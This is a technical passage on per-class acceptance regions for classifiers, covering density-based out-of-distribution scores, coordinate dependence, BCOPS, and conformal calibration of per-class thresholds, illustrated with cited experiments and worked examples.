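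−log p(h|k) = ½ (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k) + ½ log((2π)ᵐ |Σ|).

The first term is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of the data in each direction. The second term is a constant. With one feature of variance 1, the formula reduces to the score of the running example, 0.919 + (x − μ)²/2. The system stores only one vector per class and one matrix, so this score needs much less memory than a kernel density. It assumes that the classes are normal and have the same shape, and the regions fit badly if either assumption is false.

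Morteza and Li compared scores on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using six other image collections as unknown inputs. With one threshold for all classes, set to accept 95% of the known images, the distance to the nearest class average accepted 57% of the unknown images and softmax confidence accepted 80%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the figures were 37% and 51%.

A network's logits cannot replace this score because they can omit the term ½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which grows as an input moves away from the data. All classes share this term, so leaving it out of every logit does not change any label probability. In the running example with means at 0 and 2, the logits without this term are 0 for class 1 and 2x − 2 for class 2. The class-2 logit is 2 for a typical class-2 input at x = 2 and 18 for an input at x = 10, which is far from both means. A threshold that requires a high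 class-2 logit would accept the input at x = 10 before the typical one.

A more flexible option is a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that maps inputs to points z with a simple distribution. The density of x is the density of f(x) multiplied by a factor for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, trained such flows on ImageNet, with one normal distribution over z for each class. The class with the highest density was correct for 67.3% to 76.3% of the test images, depending on how much weight training gave to classification. ResNet-50, an ordinary network of similar design, reached 77.4% with about half the computation. The flows that classified best were also the worst density models, which is a drawback here because the thresholds depend on the densities.

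### One density per ImageNet class

Hechtlinger and colleagues tested separate class densities on ImageNet in 2018–2019. They represented each image by 2,048 features from a trained network called Xception and fitted a kernel density to each of the 1,000 classes. Picking the class with the highest density gave the correct label for 72.1% of the validation images, against 79% for the network itself. This is a small loss, considering that each density was fitted using only its own class's training images. Because the densities are separate, a designer can add or remove a class without refitting the others.

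The acceptance regions were less sharp. With a target miss rate of 50%, the accepted sets contained 2.7 classes on average, and 25.2% of the images got an empty set, which accounts for about half of the misses. The other misses, about 25% of all images, got sets that contained only wrong classes. Only these images could receive a wrong label under the single-acceptance rule, so its error rate is at most about half of what the miss rate alone allows.

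The paper also lists results for the first 20 validation images at a target miss rate of 70%. Nine have an empty set and six have several classes. The remaining five have one class each, which is correct for a mousetrap, a cougar and a recreational vehicle but wrong for an alp ("ski") and a cradle ("sleeping bag"). The single-acceptance rule would reject 15 of the 20 images and mislabel two.

One of these images, a brain coral, shows how a stricter threshold can create an error. At a target miss rate of 80%, its accepted set contained "brain coral" and "coral reef", so the single-acceptance rule would reject it. At 90%, only "coral reef" was left, and the same rule would assign the wrong label. At 95%, the set was empty.

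The densities did well on inputs that were very different from ImageNet photographs. At a target miss rate of only 1%, all 100 images of random noise got an empty set. At a target of 50%, all 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock did too, while an ordinary network gave seven of them labels such as "spider web" or "poncho" with a probability above 0.5. About a quarter of ordinary images also get an empty set at that target, but 11 out of 11 is still a clear result. A photograph of a boxing match, which belongs to no ImageNet class, got an empty set at 55%, but a single image at such a high miss rate is weak evidence.

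In the last experiment, a network trained to classify the sex of celebrities from face photographs in the CelebA collection was 96.3% accurate on new CelebA images but only 57.7% accurate on IMDB-Wiki, a collection with less uniform pictures. With class densities on the network's features, nearly all misses on CelebA were empty sets, so the rate of wrong assignments was far below the miss rate. On IMDB-Wiki, the designer could still choose between kinds of failure, since loose thresholds assigned many faces to both sexes and strict ones assigned many to neither.

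Kernel densities did much worse in later tests, which used unknown inputs that were harder to reject than noise or abstract paintings. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) fitted a kernel density to the features of a smaller network, ResNet-18, trained on 200 ImageNet classes. A random unknown image scored as more foreign than a random known one 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

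### Why foreign inputs can have a high density

A density model can also assign higher density to foreign inputs than to its own training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on the pixels of CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The negative log-density, which is lower when density is higher, averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 for the house numbers. Over the 3,072 pixel values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits. A threshold loose enough to accept most CIFAR-10 images would accept most house numbers too.

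Two other kinds of density model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained flows did not help. In the reverse experiment, a flow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density, as expected.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the two collections. Their average pixel values are similar, but the house numbers vary less around them. If both collections have the same mean x₀, a second-order approximation of the difference in average log-density is

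½ Tr[H (Σ_new − Σ_train)],

where Tr sums the diagonal entries of a matrix, H contains the second derivatives of the log-density at x₀, and the two Σ are covariance matrices. If the log-density curves downward from x₀ and the new images vary less, the result is positive, so the new images have the higher density. For a restricted type of flow, the approximation gives this sign whatever the trained parameters are. It also predicts that turning images greyer, which reduces their variance, should raise their density, and in the experiments it did.

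The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose an unknown class has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Its average score for class 1 is 0.919 + 0.125 = 1.04, lower than the average of 1.42 for class 1's own inputs, and class 1 accepts almost all of the unknown inputs. This is hard to avoid in one dimension, because the unknown inputs lie where class 1 is most common. In many dimensions, they can lie where inputs from the known class almost never occur. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all of its inputs lie about 55 units away. A threshold that rejects only low densities therefore accepts an input at the centre, even though such an input is extremely unusual for this class.

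A typicality test addresses this by also rejecting inputs whose density is too high. The score for class k is the distance between −log p(x|k) and its average over that class.

### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out a problem that remains even when the model's density is exactly right. Densities depend on the coordinates in which someone records the inputs. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, then

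p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together. Thresholding a density score can therefore give different results for the same input depending on whether an instrument reports a quantity or its logarithm, even though that choice should not affect whether the input counts as out-of-distribution.

In the running example with means at 0 and 2, suppose the instrument records z = eˣ instead of x. The score for a class with mean μ becomes 0.919 + (x − μ)²/2 + x, which is lowest at x = μ − 1 instead of at the mean. To keep 95% of its own inputs, class 1 now has to accept everything from −3.65 to 1.65, and class 2 everything from −1.65 to 3.65. The miss rates are still 5%, but the regions overlap much more:

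| Class-1 inputs | Density of x | Density of z = eˣ |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | 49% | 5% |
| Labelled as class 2 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Rejected | 48% | 90% |

Both columns use the true densities of the same inputs. The change of units alone makes the system almost useless for class 1.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can alter density scores almost arbitrarily. One change makes the density uniform, so every input gets the same score. More generally, a change of coordinates can turn the density into any continuous function with a lower bound above zero. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of an ordinary input and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Typicality tests have the same problem because they use the same densities.

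These constructions are worst cases, and engineers rarely choose coordinates to defeat a detector. But cameras, image formats and trained networks all transform their inputs in ways that nobody chose with density scores in mind. Anyone who uses density as a score implicitly assumes that the coordinates suit the task.

### Comparing a class with a background

The ratio of the class density p(x|k) to a background density b(x) does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. This holds for any b, but the designer has to choose one, which amounts to guessing where out-of-distribution inputs lie.

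A plain density score also relies on such a guess, because it is the ratio of the known data's density to a uniform background. Järve and colleagues show that the density of the known data gives the best possible ranking if the unknown inputs are uniformly distributed. But a background that is uniform in eˣ has a density that grows exponentially in x. Using it assumes that foreign inputs are more common on the right, which is why the regions in the example moved to the left.

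Guan and Tibshirani take the background from the inputs that the system has to classify. Their method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), uses labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which may include unknown classes. They start from an optimisation problem:

minimise ∫ |C(x)| w(x) dx, subject to P_k(x ∈ A_k) ≥ 1 − α for every known class k.

Here |C(x)| is the number of classes that accept x, and w(x) is the weight given to keeping that number small at x. Since |C(x)| is a sum with one term per class, we can solve the problem separately for each class k by finding the region that contains a fraction 1 − α of class k and has the smallest total weight.

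By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best region again contains the inputs whose ratio exceeds a threshold. The ratio here is f_k(x)/w(x), where f_k(x) = p(x|k), because the inputs with the highest ratio contribute the most class-k probability per unit of weight.

A constant weight w gives the plain density as the score. If w is the density of the training data, the ratio is proportional to the label probability p(k|x), which leads to the regions of Sadinle and colleagues. BCOPS uses the density of the test inputs, f_test, so it minimises the average number of labels per test input. When each class accepts exactly 1 − α of its own inputs, correct labels contribute a fixed amount to this average, so minimising it minimises the average number of wrong labels, including every label given to an input of an unknown class.

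Estimating f_k and f_test separately would be difficult in high dimensions, but a classifier can learn their ratio directly:

1. Split the training data and the test inputs at random into two halves.
2. In each half, and for each known class k, train a two-way classifier to tell the training examples of class k from the test inputs. With equally many of both, its ideal output is f_k/(f_k + f_test), which ranks inputs in the same order as f_k/f_test.
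3. Use the classifier from one half to score the test inputs and the class-k examples in the other half.
4. Accept a test input into class k unless its output is among roughly the lowest α of the outputs for those class-k examples.

Because of the split, no classifier scores an input it was trained on, so the miss rates stay within their targets on average even if the classifiers are poor.

### Why plain density regions overlap

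Guan and Tibshirani compared three scores in a simulation with ten measurements per input. In the first measurement, class 1 has mean 0, and class 2 has mean 3 and a smaller spread. The other nine measurements are standard normal in both classes. The outliers resemble class 1 except in the second measurement, where their mean is 3. Guan and Tibshirani used 1,000 training examples and 500 test inputs each from class 1, class 2 and the outliers. They set the target miss rate at 5% and estimated the two ratios with random forests, which combine many decision trees.

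| Score | Outliers with an empty set | Known inputs given only the correct label | Miss rate, class 1 | Miss rate, class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain density | 46% | 57% | 4% | 3% |
| Ratio to training data | 20% | 94% | 6% | 5% |
| Ratio to test data (BCOPS) | 84% | 95% | 4% | 3% |

The miss rates are similar, so all three scores give nearly the same bound on wrong assignments. The scores differ greatly in how many known inputs they label and how many outliers they reject.

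The plain density does badly because it adds up the deviations in all ten measurements. For the true density of class 1, the score depends on the squared distance from the class mean. This squared distance averages 10 for class 1 inputs, and a region that holds 95% of them extends to 18.3. For class 2 inputs, it averages a little over 18, with a little over 9 coming from the first measurement and about 9 from the other nine. Class 1 therefore accepts about half of class 2's inputs. It would accept less than a tenth of them if the score used only the first measurement.

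The outliers have an average squared distance of 19 from class 1, so about half of them pass as well. Random variation in the uninformative measurements makes the region so wide that it can include points with a large deviation in the one measurement that matters.

Factors that both densities share cancel in a ratio. The ratio to the training data therefore depends only on the first measurement, which separates the two known classes well but cannot distinguish the outliers from class 1. Because the test data contain these outliers, the ratio to the test data also depends on the second measurement and can detect the outliers.

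The pattern was similar for handwritten digits when the training data contained only 0 to 5 and the test data contained all ten digits. BCOPS was best at rejecting the new digits, and the plain density was worst. On the six known digits, BCOPS did slightly worse than the ratio to the training data, and both did much better than the plain density.

The advantage of BCOPS depends on a batch of test inputs that contains the outliers. If a new kind of outlier first appears after training, the method doesn't ensure that its ratio will be low. Guan and Tibshirani also use the unlabelled batch to estimate what share of outliers the system rejects. The computation grows with the number of classes because each class needs two classifiers, or 2,000 for ImageNet. Each new batch requires training them again.

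### Densities of learned features

Järve and colleagues tested whether density scores fail because the underlying models are trained on pixels. They trained a diffusion model, which learns a distribution by removing noise from examples, on ResNet-18 features instead of images, and used it to compute a density for each input. They also tried a variant that maps the features to the noisy end of the diffusion process and uses their Gaussian density there, without correcting for how the process stretches space.

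On CIFAR-10, the house numbers no longer scored as more familiar than the training classes. A random house number scored as more foreign than a random CIFAR-10 image about 93% of the time with the full density and 94% with the variant. But with the threshold set to keep 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the variant still accepted 21% of the house numbers.

The table shows the same percentage, averaged over several collections of unknown images. Guessing gives 50%. "Near" collections resemble the known classes more than "far" collections do. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance under a single normal distribution fitted to all the training data, so it is a ratio with that distribution as the background.

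| Score on ResNet-18 features | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 | 92.2 | 82.6 | 88.1 |
| Diffusion model, full density | 87.3 | 91.7 | 52.2 | 63.8 |
| Diffusion model, noisy end only | 89.4 | 92.5 | 59.1 | 71.1 |
| Single normal distribution | 69.2 | 75.4 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
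| Kernel density | 59.6 | 60.8 | 50.7 | 50.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the diffusion densities came close to the best scores, which supports the idea that density scores work better on features than on pixels. On 200 ImageNet classes, they did worse than a single normal distribution. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or needed more training. Conditioning the model on a class made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly worsened the ImageNet results, so using one density per class had no clear advantage in this test.

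The diffusion model took about 200 minutes to train on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and almost 19 hours for the ImageNet classes. The normal distribution and the kernel density each took less than a minute to fit on a laptop processor. Nearest-neighbour distance did better than the diffusion densities in all four columns and needs no density model. But the comparison used one threshold for all classes, so it does not show how many inputs each score would reject under the single-acceptance rule.

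## Setting each threshold from held-out data

The bound e_j ≤ m_j is useful only to a designer who knows the miss rate m_j, and computing m_j exactly requires knowing the distribution P_j. A designer who doesn't know P_j can instead use a calibration set of labelled examples held out from training. Their scores indicate where the scores of future inputs from the same class will fall. A counting rule turns the calibration scores into a threshold whose miss rate is, on average, within the target. The rule works for any distribution and any score, even a bad one.

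### The procedure

1. Divide the labelled examples at random into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Train the classifier and fix every class score S_k using the training part only.
3. For each class k, compute S_k for the n_k calibration examples of that class and sort the results from lowest to highest.
4. Set τ_k to the r-th smallest score, where r = ⌈(n_k + 1)(1 − α_k)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

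With 100 examples and a 5% target, 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which rounds up to 96, so τ_k is the 96th smallest score and rejects four of the class's calibration examples. The "+ 1" accounts for the new input. Without it, the threshold would be the 95th smallest score and the average miss rate would be 6/101, or 5.9%.

If r is larger than n_k, no calibration score is high enough, and the threshold has to be infinite. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) notes that this happens whenever n_k is below 1/α_k − 1. The smallest usable sample is therefore 9 examples for a 10% target, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With 19 examples and a 5% target, the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores.

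A class with an infinite threshold accepts every input. Under the single-acceptance rule, no other class can then be the only one to accept an input, so the system either assigns the input to this class or rejects it. If two classes have infinite thresholds because they have too few examples, the system rejects every input.

### Why the average miss rate stays within the target

The proof assumes that the calibration examples of class k and a new input of class k are exchangeable, which means that every order of these n_k + 1 items is equally likely. Independent draws from P_k satisfy this condition. The argument then has three steps:

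1. By exchangeability, the new input's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n_k + 1 among all the scores. (If scores are tied, break the ties at random.)
2. Class k refuses the new input only if its score exceeds the r-th smallest calibration score, so its rank must be at least r + 1.
3. There are n_k + 1 − r such ranks, so the probability of a refusal is at most (n_k + 1 − r)/(n_k + 1). Since r is at least (n_k + 1)(1 − α_k), this is at most α_k.

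The proof involves only inputs of class k, so the class proportions and the other classes' thresholds make no difference.

Guan and Tibshirani also describe a version that needs no separate calibration set. The score may depend on all n_k + 1 items, including the new input, as long as it treats them symmetrically. This uses every example for both training and calibration, but the system has to retrain the score for each new input, so they split the data instead.

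### What the average hides

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs, so the threshold from any one set may be too strict or too loose. If the scores are continuous, the true miss rate varies across calibration sets according to a Beta(n_k + 1 − r, r) distribution. For 100 examples and a 5% target, this is Beta(5, 96), with a mean of 4.95% and a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points.

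In the running example, class 1 should accept inputs within 1.96 of its mean. With 100 calibration examples, 90% of calibration sets give a true miss rate between 2.0% and 8.9%, which correspond to acceptance distances of 2.33 and 1.70. The bound on wrong assignments varies just as much. Smaller samples increase the variation. Ding and colleagues calculate that with 10 examples and a 10% target, the true miss rate has about a 10.7% chance of exceeding 20%.

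A designer can instead require the miss rate to stay below α_k with a stated confidence. Let q be the ideal threshold, which exactly a fraction α_k of class-k scores exceed. The true miss rate is above α_k only if τ_k is below q. If the class refuses c of its calibration examples, this happens exactly when at most c of the n_k scores lie above q. Each score lies above q with probability α_k, so

P(m_k > α_k) = P(Binomial(n_k, α_k) ≤ c).

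To keep this probability at or below δ, the designer chooses the largest c for which the right-hand side is at most δ. The loosest finite threshold is the largest calibration score, where c = 0 and the condition becomes (1 − α_k)^n_k ≤ δ. At 95% confidence, this requires at least 59 examples for a 5% target and 299 for a 1% target.

The table compares the two rules for a 5% target:

| Calibration examples | Refused under the average rule | Standard deviation of the true miss rate | Chance that it exceeds 5% | Refused under the 95%-confidence rule | Average miss rate under that rule |
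|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 4.8 points | 38% | not possible | – |
| 59 | 2 | 2.8 points | 43% | 0 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 4 | 2.1 points | 44% | 1 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 0.7 points | 48% | 38 | 3.9% |

More data makes the average rule more precise, but its chance of exceeding 5% approaches one half because 5% is its target. The confidence rule has a lower target, which widens the acceptance regions and creates more conflicts between classes. Both effects are substantial with 100 examples and small with 1,000.

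### All classes at once

If ten classes have 100 calibration examples each and the designer uses the average rule, the chance that all ten true miss rates are at most 5% is 0.564¹⁰, or about 0.3%. The overall error Σ π_j m_j may still be acceptable, since its average over calibration sets is at most 5% if every class has a 5% target. But guaranteeing a limit for every class at once requires a correction.

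By the union bound, the probability that at least one of K thresholds fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, so limiting each class's failure probability to δ/K keeps the overall probability at or below δ. With a 5% target for each class and 95% confidence for all classes together, the smallest usable sample per class is 59 for one class, 104 for ten, 149 for a hundred and 194 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in K requires only 45 more examples per class, but a thousand classes need 194,000 calibration examples in total.

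### One shared threshold or one per class

A designer with little data may pool all calibration scores and set a single threshold. The same proof then bounds the overall miss rate, but not the rate for each class. Suppose class 1 has a standard deviation of 1 and supplies 90% of the inputs, class 2 has a standard deviation of 2 and supplies 10%, and the score is the distance from the class mean. A shared threshold of about 2.23 meets an overall target of 5% but rejects 2.6% of class-1 inputs and 27% of class-2 inputs. Separate thresholds of 1.96 and 3.92 reject 5% of each.

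Ding and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet examples to set one threshold for all classes, with a target miss rate of 10%. The overall miss rate was 10.2%, but it was 49.2% for water jugs and 0.8% for flamingos. Nearly half of all water jugs could therefore have received a wrong label without contradicting the guarantee, even though the classes are roughly balanced.

In 2021, Guarrera and colleagues compared a single shared threshold with separate thresholds for each class on seven image classifiers with between 10 and 1,000 classes, setting thresholds to keep 95% of the known images. When they used the highest logit as the score on ImageNet, the shared threshold kept between 72.9% and 100% of the images in each class, and separate thresholds kept between 90.0% and 94.9%. The shared threshold did worst with a score learned by a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around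 the known data. On a set of German traffic signs, the shared threshold kept only 0.8% of the images in one class, while separate thresholds kept at least 93.3% in every class.

These figures group images by the class that the classifier predicted, so they do not measure the miss rate m_j of each true class. The separate thresholds were also probably tested on the same images that set them, because their results on CIFAR-10 varied by only 0.03 percentage points between classes, while chance alone would produce about 0.7 points with 1,000 new images per class. Separate thresholds raised the share of unknown images accepted from 57% to 65% on ImageNet but lowered it from 73% to 71% for one CIFAR-100 network.

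The contrast is greater when one class is rare. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested seven kinds of classifier on 15 two-class data sets, including credit defaults, fraud and medical records. With a 10% target, a shared threshold rejected on average 69.5% of the rare class's inputs, and separate thresholds rejected 7.8%. For one type of model on truck component records, 1.7% of which were failures, the shared threshold rejected 99.2% of the failures and separate thresholds rejected 10.2%.

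With this protection, the share of inputs the system sent to a person rose from 12.5% to 38.3%. As under the single-acceptance rule, the system sends an input to a person unless exactly one class accepts it. Singh and colleagues also warn that thresholds become unreliable with fewer than 30 to 50 examples of the rare class. The binomial formula gives a similar minimum of 29 examples for a 10% target and 95% confidence.

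### Calibrated thresholds against tuned ones

Separate thresholds may perform no better in daily use than thresholds tuned for low cost. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) tested this on synthetic passport photographs, checking 14 requirements such as open eyes and no sunglasses. For each requirement, a small classifier scored the labels "compliant" and "violation", and the system asked for a retake unless exactly one label passed its threshold.

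With a shared threshold and a 10% target, the overall miss rates were close to 10%, but the average miss rate for violations was 19%, and for one requirement it was 63%. With separate thresholds, every requirement's miss rate averaged between 8% and 11% over ten random splits of the data. In a single split, the miss rates ranged from 0% to 24%, because the calibration and test samples were small.

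The comparison with tuned rules looked different. One tuned rule asked for a retake when the classifier's confidence was below a limit, and another used two limits chosen to minimise a cost. The table averages over the 14 requirements and five divisions of the data:

| Rule | Compliant cases flagged as violations | Violations passed as compliant | Retakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned confidence limit | 2.7% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
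| Two tuned limits | 1.5% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| Shared calibrated threshold | 3.5% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Separate calibrated thresholds | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.4% |

The tuned rules raised fewer false alarms and needed fewer retakes, with similar shares of violations passed as compliant. This is not very surprising, because with two classes all four rules compare one probability with limits and differ only in how the designer picks those limits. Separate calibrated thresholds guarantee that, on average, at most 10% of violations pass as compliant, and the measured share was 3.9%. The tuned limits have no such guarantee for new photographs. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova therefore recommend calibrated thresholds when an issuing authority needs a documented limit on missed violations, and tuned rules when it mainly wants few false alarms.

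They also tried to guarantee that all 14 accepted sets for a photograph would contain the right label at once. Without a correction, all 14 did so for only 27% of photographs. Correcting for this by dividing the 10% miss-rate target by 14 requires at least 139 violation examples per requirement, but even the requirement with the most violations had a median of 114. The thresholds for violations were therefore almost always infinite, and every photograph went to retake. Dividing the miss-rate target multiplies the required sample roughly by K, whereas dividing the failure probability δ makes it grow only with the logarithm of K.

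The system accepts a photograph only if every requirement gets the single label "compliant". It can therefore make the most serious error, accepting a photograph with a violation, only if the set for the violated requirement misses that violation, which has an average probability of at most 10%. Avoiding this error does not require all 14 sets to be right.

### Many classes with few examples

Ding and colleagues studied what to do when there are hundreds of classes and too few examples for each. Their method, clustered conformal prediction, pools classes whose scores have similar distributions:

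1. Split the calibration set into two parts.
2. In the first part, describe each class by a few quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90% point.
3. Group classes with similar quantiles using k-means, a standard clustering method. Put classes with too few examples for this step into a separate group.
4. In the second part, pool the scores within each cluster and set one threshold per cluster. For the separate group, use a threshold computed from all classes together.

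The following results are for ImageNet with a 10% target and a softmax-based score. The gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between a class's miss rate and 10%.

| Average examples per class | Classes accepting an input: shared | Separate | Clustered | Gap: shared | Separate | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 354.4 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 23.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
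| 50 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

When classes average 10 held-out examples, many have fewer than the 9 needed to set a threshold, so they accept every input. The single-acceptance rule would then reject every input, because more than one class accepts it. Clustering the classes avoids this and brings the miss rates closer to the target than a shared threshold does.

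The designer loses the guarantee for each class, because the average miss rate of a cluster is at most α but the rate for one class in it can exceed α. If all classes in a cluster have the same score distribution, the guarantee holds for each class. If the cumulative distributions of any two classes in it differ by at most ε at every score, each class's miss rate and its rate of wrong assignments are both at most α + ε on average.

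ε is unknown, and it is hard to estimate for the classes that need pooling. Even if 20 examples come from the pooled distribution itself, their observed distribution will differ from it by more than 0.29 about 5% of the time. A sample of 20 therefore cannot confirm that ε is only a few percentage points.

Ding and colleagues suggest a shared threshold when most classes have fewer than about 10 calibration examples, and clustering classes with similar scores when classes average 20 to 75. They recommend separate thresholds once even the rarest class has about 100. These limits come from experiments with a 10% target, and a stricter target would need more data. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also groups classes by a known hierarchy, which is easier to interpret than grouping by similar scores but less suited to calibration.

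*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) points out that clustering still divides the calibration data, which is a problem when a few classes supply most of the examples. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) instead sets each threshold between the value shared by all classes and the class's own value. The designer can gradually trade small accepted sets for more even miss rates, but only the overall guarantee remains, not one for each class.

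Some classes have no calibration examples. In two collections of plant and wildlife photographs, the median class has only two or three examples outside the training set. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) uses the weights of the classifier's final layer to estimate thresholds for classes without calibration examples. These weights indicate how close a class is to its competitors, and classes with close competitors tend to need looser thresholds. A regression learns this relationship from classes that have calibration examples, then predicts an adjustment to the shared threshold for the others.

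In a test on 300 ImageNet classes with all their calibration examples removed, the method raised the worst class's acceptance rate by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0) without changing the average number of accepted classes. The best of eight existing methods gained 1.6 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. However, grouping classes by the same weight measurements gained 5.4 points, so the regression may add little. In one data split, the worst class's acceptance rate rose from 65.8% to 69.1%, still far below the 90% target. The overall guarantee covers only the classes that supplied calibration examples, and no method can guarantee a miss rate for a class without any.

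Such thresholds are also hard to check. When Octadion and colleagues reduced the test set to fewer than about 35 examples per class, even adjustments based on the true test labels no longer measurably improved results for the worst class.

### What voids the guarantee

The proof fails if new inputs of a class are not exchangeable with its calibration examples. This can happen because the inputs change after calibration or because of mistakes in preparing the data.

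If the score is tuned on the calibration examples, their scores are no longer comparable with those of new inputs. In the extreme case, a score could be 0 for every calibration example and 1 for everything else. The threshold would then be 0, and the classifier would reject every new input for that class.

Choosing among several fixed scores is less harmful. Suppose ten equally good scores are each calibrated on 100 examples with a 5% target miss rate, and their calibration errors are independent. If the designer picks the score with the tightest acceptance regions, it will also have the highest true miss rate, which will be above 8.5% half the time. Real scores are usually correlated, so the effect should be smaller. The designer can correct for it by choosing the score on separate data or by applying the union bound to all the candidates.

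Octadion and colleagues measured the effect of reusing calibration examples to fit their adjustments. Overall acceptance was 89.94%, compared with 90.12% for the shared threshold on the same data. The loss is small, but they fitted only a simple regression and one scaling factor.

Copies of training examples in the calibration set can make a class's threshold too strict, because a classifier usually gives low out-of-distribution scores to examples it has seen in training. If a fifth of the calibration examples are copies and all of them pass, the 5% that the class refuses must come from the remaining four fifths, so the true miss rate for new inputs is 6.25%. Copies shared between the calibration and test sets can hide this error, because those test inputs are not new.

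Near-duplicates cause the same problem. In the passport study, 247 of the 275 synthetic people appeared in photographs of more than one type of violation. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova therefore divided the data by person instead of by photograph, so that no face would appear in both the calibration and test sets. A calibration set with 15 photographs of each person still contains less information than an equally large set in which every photograph shows a different person, so the Beta formula will understate the variation in the miss rate.

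Mislabelled calibration examples can make a threshold either too loose or too strict. In the running example with means at 0 and 4, suppose that 10% of the examples labelled class 1 really come from class 2. To keep 95% of the examples labelled class 1, the class has to accept inputs within 4.0 of its mean instead of 1.96. Its miss rate falls almost to zero, so the bound on wrong assignments still holds for class 1. But class 1 now accepts half of all class-2 inputs instead of 2%, which leads to many more rejections, and it accepts unknown inputs over a range more than twice as wide.

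If annotators mislabel the most unusual members of a class, the threshold rejects more of that class than intended. For example, if the hardest 5% of class-1 inputs all carry other labels, the calibration examples represent only the easier 95%. A threshold that rejects 5% of those examples also rejects the hardest inputs, so the true miss rate is 5% + 0.95 × 5%, or about 9.8%.

Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, tested how random label errors affect BCOPS. They changed labels in the training data, which BCOPS also uses for calibration. They used Guan and Tibshirani's two-class simulation and handwritten-digit task, and added a similar simulation with ten classes.

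With a 5% target, the miss rates in the two-class simulation stayed stable up to about 40% noise, and the average miss rates in the other two tests almost never exceeded the target. But in all three tests, the share of unknown inputs with an empty accepted set fell sharply within the first 10% of noise, then recovered at higher noise levels. Barreto de Farias and de Castro suspect that the accepted sets in the two larger tests had grown to include most or all classes. A designer who checked only the miss rates would not have noticed the drop in empty sets.

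## Measuring how often a class accepts inputs of another class

The miss-rate bound does not depend on how far apart the classes are. If the means in the running example are 0 and 6, class 2 accepts inputs from 4.04 to 7.96, where only about 3 in 100,000 class-1 inputs fall. The bound on the class-1 error is still 5%, because class 1 refuses 5% of its own inputs. The bound also fails under the top-class rule. A designer can address both problems by measuring the cross-class acceptance β_jk, the probability that class k accepts an input of class j.

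### A bound that holds under either rule

Under both rules, the system assigns an input to class k only if class k accepts it. A wrong assignment of a class-j input therefore requires at least one other class to accept it, so

e_j ≤ P_j(some class k ≠ j accepts x) ≤ Σ β_jk, summed over all k ≠ j.

The sum can exceed the middle term because it counts an input twice if two wrong classes accept it. Under the single-acceptance rule the miss-rate bound holds as well, and the smaller of the two applies:

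e_j ≤ min(m_j, Σ β_jk).

With the means at 0 and 4, β_12 is 2.07%, which is exactly the error under the single-acceptance rule. With the means at 0 and 2, β_12 is 48.4%, so the tighter bound on that rule's error is the 5% from the miss rate. The only bound for the top-class rule is 48.4%. No smaller bound would hold for every mix of classes, because the rule's error reached 48.4% when class 2 was nine times as common as class 1.

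Widening the acceptance regions lowers the miss rates and raises the cross-class acceptances, so the two bounds move in opposite directions. With the means at 0 and 4 and the same width for both classes, the smaller of the two bounds never exceeds 3.2%. It is largest when each class accepts inputs within about 2.15 of its mean.

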